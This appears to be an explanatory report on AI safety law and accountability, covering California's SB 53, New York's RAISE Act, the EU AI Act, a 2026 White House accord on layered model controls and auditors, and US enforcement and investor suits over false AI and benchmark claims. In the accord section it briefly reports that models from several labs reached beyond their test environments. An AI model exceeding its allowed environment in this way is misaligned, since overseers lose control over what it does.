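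A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that this rule would encourage companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. The law limits that problem by requiring large developers to address the subject in a published framework. They could still say less about it in interviews and blog posts, which more people read.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. At its October run rate, Anthropic sells $1 million worth about every six and a half minutes, so the bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

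The computing threshold may also leave out some strong models. If Anthropic's statement about its training compute is right, SB 53 doesn't require a report on most of the Claude models released in 2026, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Starting by January 2027, a state agency has to recommend each year whether to update the definition.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026 to match SB 53 closely. It uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue and exempts universities doing academic research. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, and the attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't require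 outside testing or an audit.

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed that proposal as not enacted.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, but may do this testing itself. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

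Unlike the American laws, the Act lets a regulator demand access to a model. The European Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code as well as ordinary access. It can use this power to investigate systemic risk or, when a company's documents are insufficient, to check whether the company has obeyed the Act. It can't demand access just to check an advertised benchmark score.

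The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company for refusing access or for answering its requests with incorrect or misleading information. For Anthropic, the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1 billion based on the first nine months of 2026 alone, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

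The Act doesn't cover military systems or models that a company uses only for research before release. Developers of open-source models must prepare fewer documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. For models that went on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act requires developers to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. For models with systemic risk, the technical file that the Commission can request must include evaluation results. A company that knowingly sent the Commission a false score in that file could face a fine, but the Act has no similar rule for the table of scores a company posts on its website when it launches a model.

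Companies can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter goes further on outside testing. Signatories agree to hire qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early enough (for instance, with a public call lasting 20 business days) and still find no qualified evaluator.

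The second exception may matter in practice because so few people can do this work. The code also requires companies to send the Commission a detailed report on each model, but the public gets a summary only where publication would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

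Exaggerated benchmark scores are more likely to break the EU's older rules on advertising. Those rules forbid traders to mislead consumers or other businesses about a product's main features, explicitly including the results of tests on it. A court or regulator can require the advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim. National authorities enforce the rules, so a score that misled customers in France could lead to a case there even if nobody's safety was at stake.

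### What the White House Accord promises

Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) linked the accord's wording to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

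The Accord describes four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
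4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers.

The Accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

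The companies can hire an auditor a month before their own minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs criteria. If the six companies write different standards, a favourable audit could mean something different for each one. They agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce this problem later.

According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduced much of the accord's text, the auditors will examine whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That doesn't include revenue, productivity claims or most benchmark scores. It might include a company's tests of hacking ability, since the controls are supposed to monitor such abilities. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House later described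 the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", but didn't explain whether this was meant to be broader than the role in the accord.

The Accord calls for each company to "partner with" an auditor, so presumably the company chooses the auditor. It doesn't state who pays, how long an auditor can serve, or what documents the auditor can see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could help design a company's controls and then judge whether they work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

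Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows why a definition would help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's conditions, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to manage without Anthropic, but since December 2025 it has had a group that helps companies adopt Claude. An evaluation that discouraged companies from using Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales. The Accord doesn't prohibit this arrangement or require Accenture to disclose it.

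OpenAI presents its work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as fulfilling its promises under the Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's own rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other safety researchers also thought Altman had promised more. The Accord, however, doesn't require access like an employee's.

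The Accord also doesn't state what the companies must publish. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, although the Accord claims that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. Publication will depend on each company's contract with its auditor. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, while OpenAI's contracts allow its assessors to publish only within limits.

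The Accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The text notes that laws could later make the same steps compulsory. In October, the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the warning doesn't give the task force any power to fine them.

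*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has enforcement powers, would help to lead the task force. The FTC has often treated a broken public promise, such as a false privacy policy, as deception. It could try the same approach with a company that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that only missed the 31 December deadline and admitted doing so.

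The government also runs a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the scheme's confidential rules. The scheme may give officials useful information about a model, but it didn't show outsiders which tests the model had faced.

### Enforcement against false AI claims

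US agencies can punish false claims about AI under existing law. The SEC can act when a company misleads investors, and the FTC when it misleads customers. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges if it believes the deception was deliberate.

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used clients' data in an AI system that chose investments | It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never done so | $225,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
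| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People helped with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, no fine (SEC, 2025) |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed over 90% of purchases without human help | Prosecutors alleged that the true rate was effectively zero | Fraud charges against its founder (SEC and Justice Department, 2025) |
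| Workado, a seller of software for detecting AI-written text | Its detector was 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% | Must have evidence for future claims and notify customers, no fine (FTC, 2025) |
| DoNotPay, an online legal service | Its chatbot could do the work of a human lawyer | It had never tested the chatbot against one | $193,000 payment (FTC, 2025) |

In most of these cases, the agency got evidence that customers couldn't have collected. Delphia's clients couldn't inspect its investment system, but SEC examiners could question its staff. After that examination, Delphia corrected some of its official filings but kept making similar claims in its marketing, which strengthened the case against it.

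Presto's customers heard a voice take their order but couldn't tell how often a person in another country stepped in. Because Presto was a listed company, the SEC treated its claim as a deception of shareholders. The SEC also found that Presto had at first used another company's technology without telling investors. It imposed no fine because Presto had cooperated and was in poor financial condition.

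The law against misleading investors also applies to private companies such as Nate. According to the charges, its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million while contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Prosecutors said he had restricted employees' access to the company's automation figures. Each of the two criminal charges carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

Workado's case is the closest to a dispute over a benchmark. An accuracy of 53% is hardly better than random guessing, which would be right half the time on an equal mix of human and AI text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only on academic writing, while Workado sold the detector for text of all kinds. The detector might have scored well on academic papers, but that wouldn't have supported the advertised claim.

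The FTC also used an outside benchmark against IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, in 2024. IntelliVision had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but its software wasn't among the 100 best in tests by NIST. The company had to stop making the claim unless it had proper tests to support it.

US advertising law requires a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. If an AI company advertised that its model completed 46% of certain tasks, the FTC could demand the test records without first proving that the figure was wrong. Outsiders could learn much of what they want to know from those records, but the FTC normally keeps them confidential and has the staff to investigate only a few companies.

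The penalties are also modest. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. None of these five companies builds frontier models, and most of their claims were very far from the truth, so the cases give little guidance on a four-point difference between two models that ran with different software.

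Competitors can also sue each other for false advertising in US courts, and they may have the money and skill to rerun each other's tests. If an advertisement claims that tests prove one model is better than another, the rival can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without having to show that its own model is better. But a company that sues over a rival's benchmark table risks having its own questioned.

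### When investors could sue

Suppose a listed AI company announces that its model completes 46% of a defined set of tasks, while its own records show 30%. An outside test exposes the error, and the company's share price falls from $200 to $170. Other AI companies' shares fall 5% the same day, which accounts for $10 of the $30 drop, so an investor who bought at $200 might recover up to $20 per share.

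To win under the main US law against securities fraud, the investor must show that:

- the statement was false or misleading;
- it was important enough to matter to a reasonable investor;
- the company knew it was wrong or was reckless about whether it was true;
- the investor relied on it;
- the investor lost money because the truth came out.

Investors in a widely traded company don't have to show that they read the announcement. Courts normally presume that the share price reflected it and that anyone who bought the shares therefore relied on it indirectly. An investor in a private company such as OpenAI usually can't use that presumption and has to prove that they personally relied on the statement.

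Proving that the company knew a figure was wrong is often the hardest part of an investor's case. The investor needs strong evidence of this at the start, because US law normally blocks access to the company's internal documents until a judge decides the case can proceed. An outside test can show that a figure is wrong, but investors would probably need a former employee's account or a leaked message to show that the company knew.

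Investors can sue over a material error in a registration statement without proving intent. A benchmark score is therefore riskier for a company there than in a blog post about a new model, so companies have good reason to keep precise capability claims out of registration statements.

Vague praise is legally safer for a company than a specific figure. If it calls its model "world-class", a judge will probably treat the phrase as puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A score of 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is different because someone can check it. "Automated research intern", the goal that OpenAI said it had reached, is between the two. It sounds like a specific achievement, but an investor would have to establish what an intern can do before showing that the statement was false.

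In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio applied this distinction to AI in a suit against Upstart, whose AI model assesses people applying for loans. The judge rejected some of the claims as too vague but allowed investors to pursue others, including one about how well the model could respond to changes in the economy. The judge found Upstart's statements in those remaining claims specific enough for the case to continue, but did not rule that they were false.

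Forecasts have extra legal protection because a prediction can be honest and still turn out wrong. A listed company is usually protected if it labels a forecast as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could change the result. Even without good warnings, investors must prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false. This statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, although courts often apply a similar principle to forecasts that come with specific warnings.

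A company can't protect a false statement about the present by attaching it to a forecast. In "Our model will do most software work by 2028, and it already does half of ours," the second clause is a claim about existing facts. Opinions in a registration statement can also create liability under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. A company that wrote that it believed its model was safe could be liable if it didn't believe this, or if it misled investors by leaving out a fact, such as that it had never tested the model.

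Leaving out bad results is often legal. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone isn't fraud under the main securities rule, but a half-truth can be. A company that never mentions a benchmark its model failed is therefore fairly safe from such a claim. If it says it leads on "every coding benchmark we ran" but leaves out three that it ran and lost, investors have a much better case.

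A warning in small print can also defeat investors' legal claim that a company misled them. When Meta announced Llama 4, it described the version with the high Chatbot Arena score as experimental. Many readers missed this, but Meta could argue that it had told investors the truth. Investors would also have to show that the score affected Meta's share price, although the company earns most of its money from advertising.

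Some investors who lose money because of an AI company's misleading figure can't sue the company for securities fraud. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that shareholders can bring such a claim only over statements about the company whose shares they bought. If OpenAI had knowingly published a false revenue figure, shareholders of Oracle and CoreWeave would probably have no such claim against it, even if the correction caused their losses.
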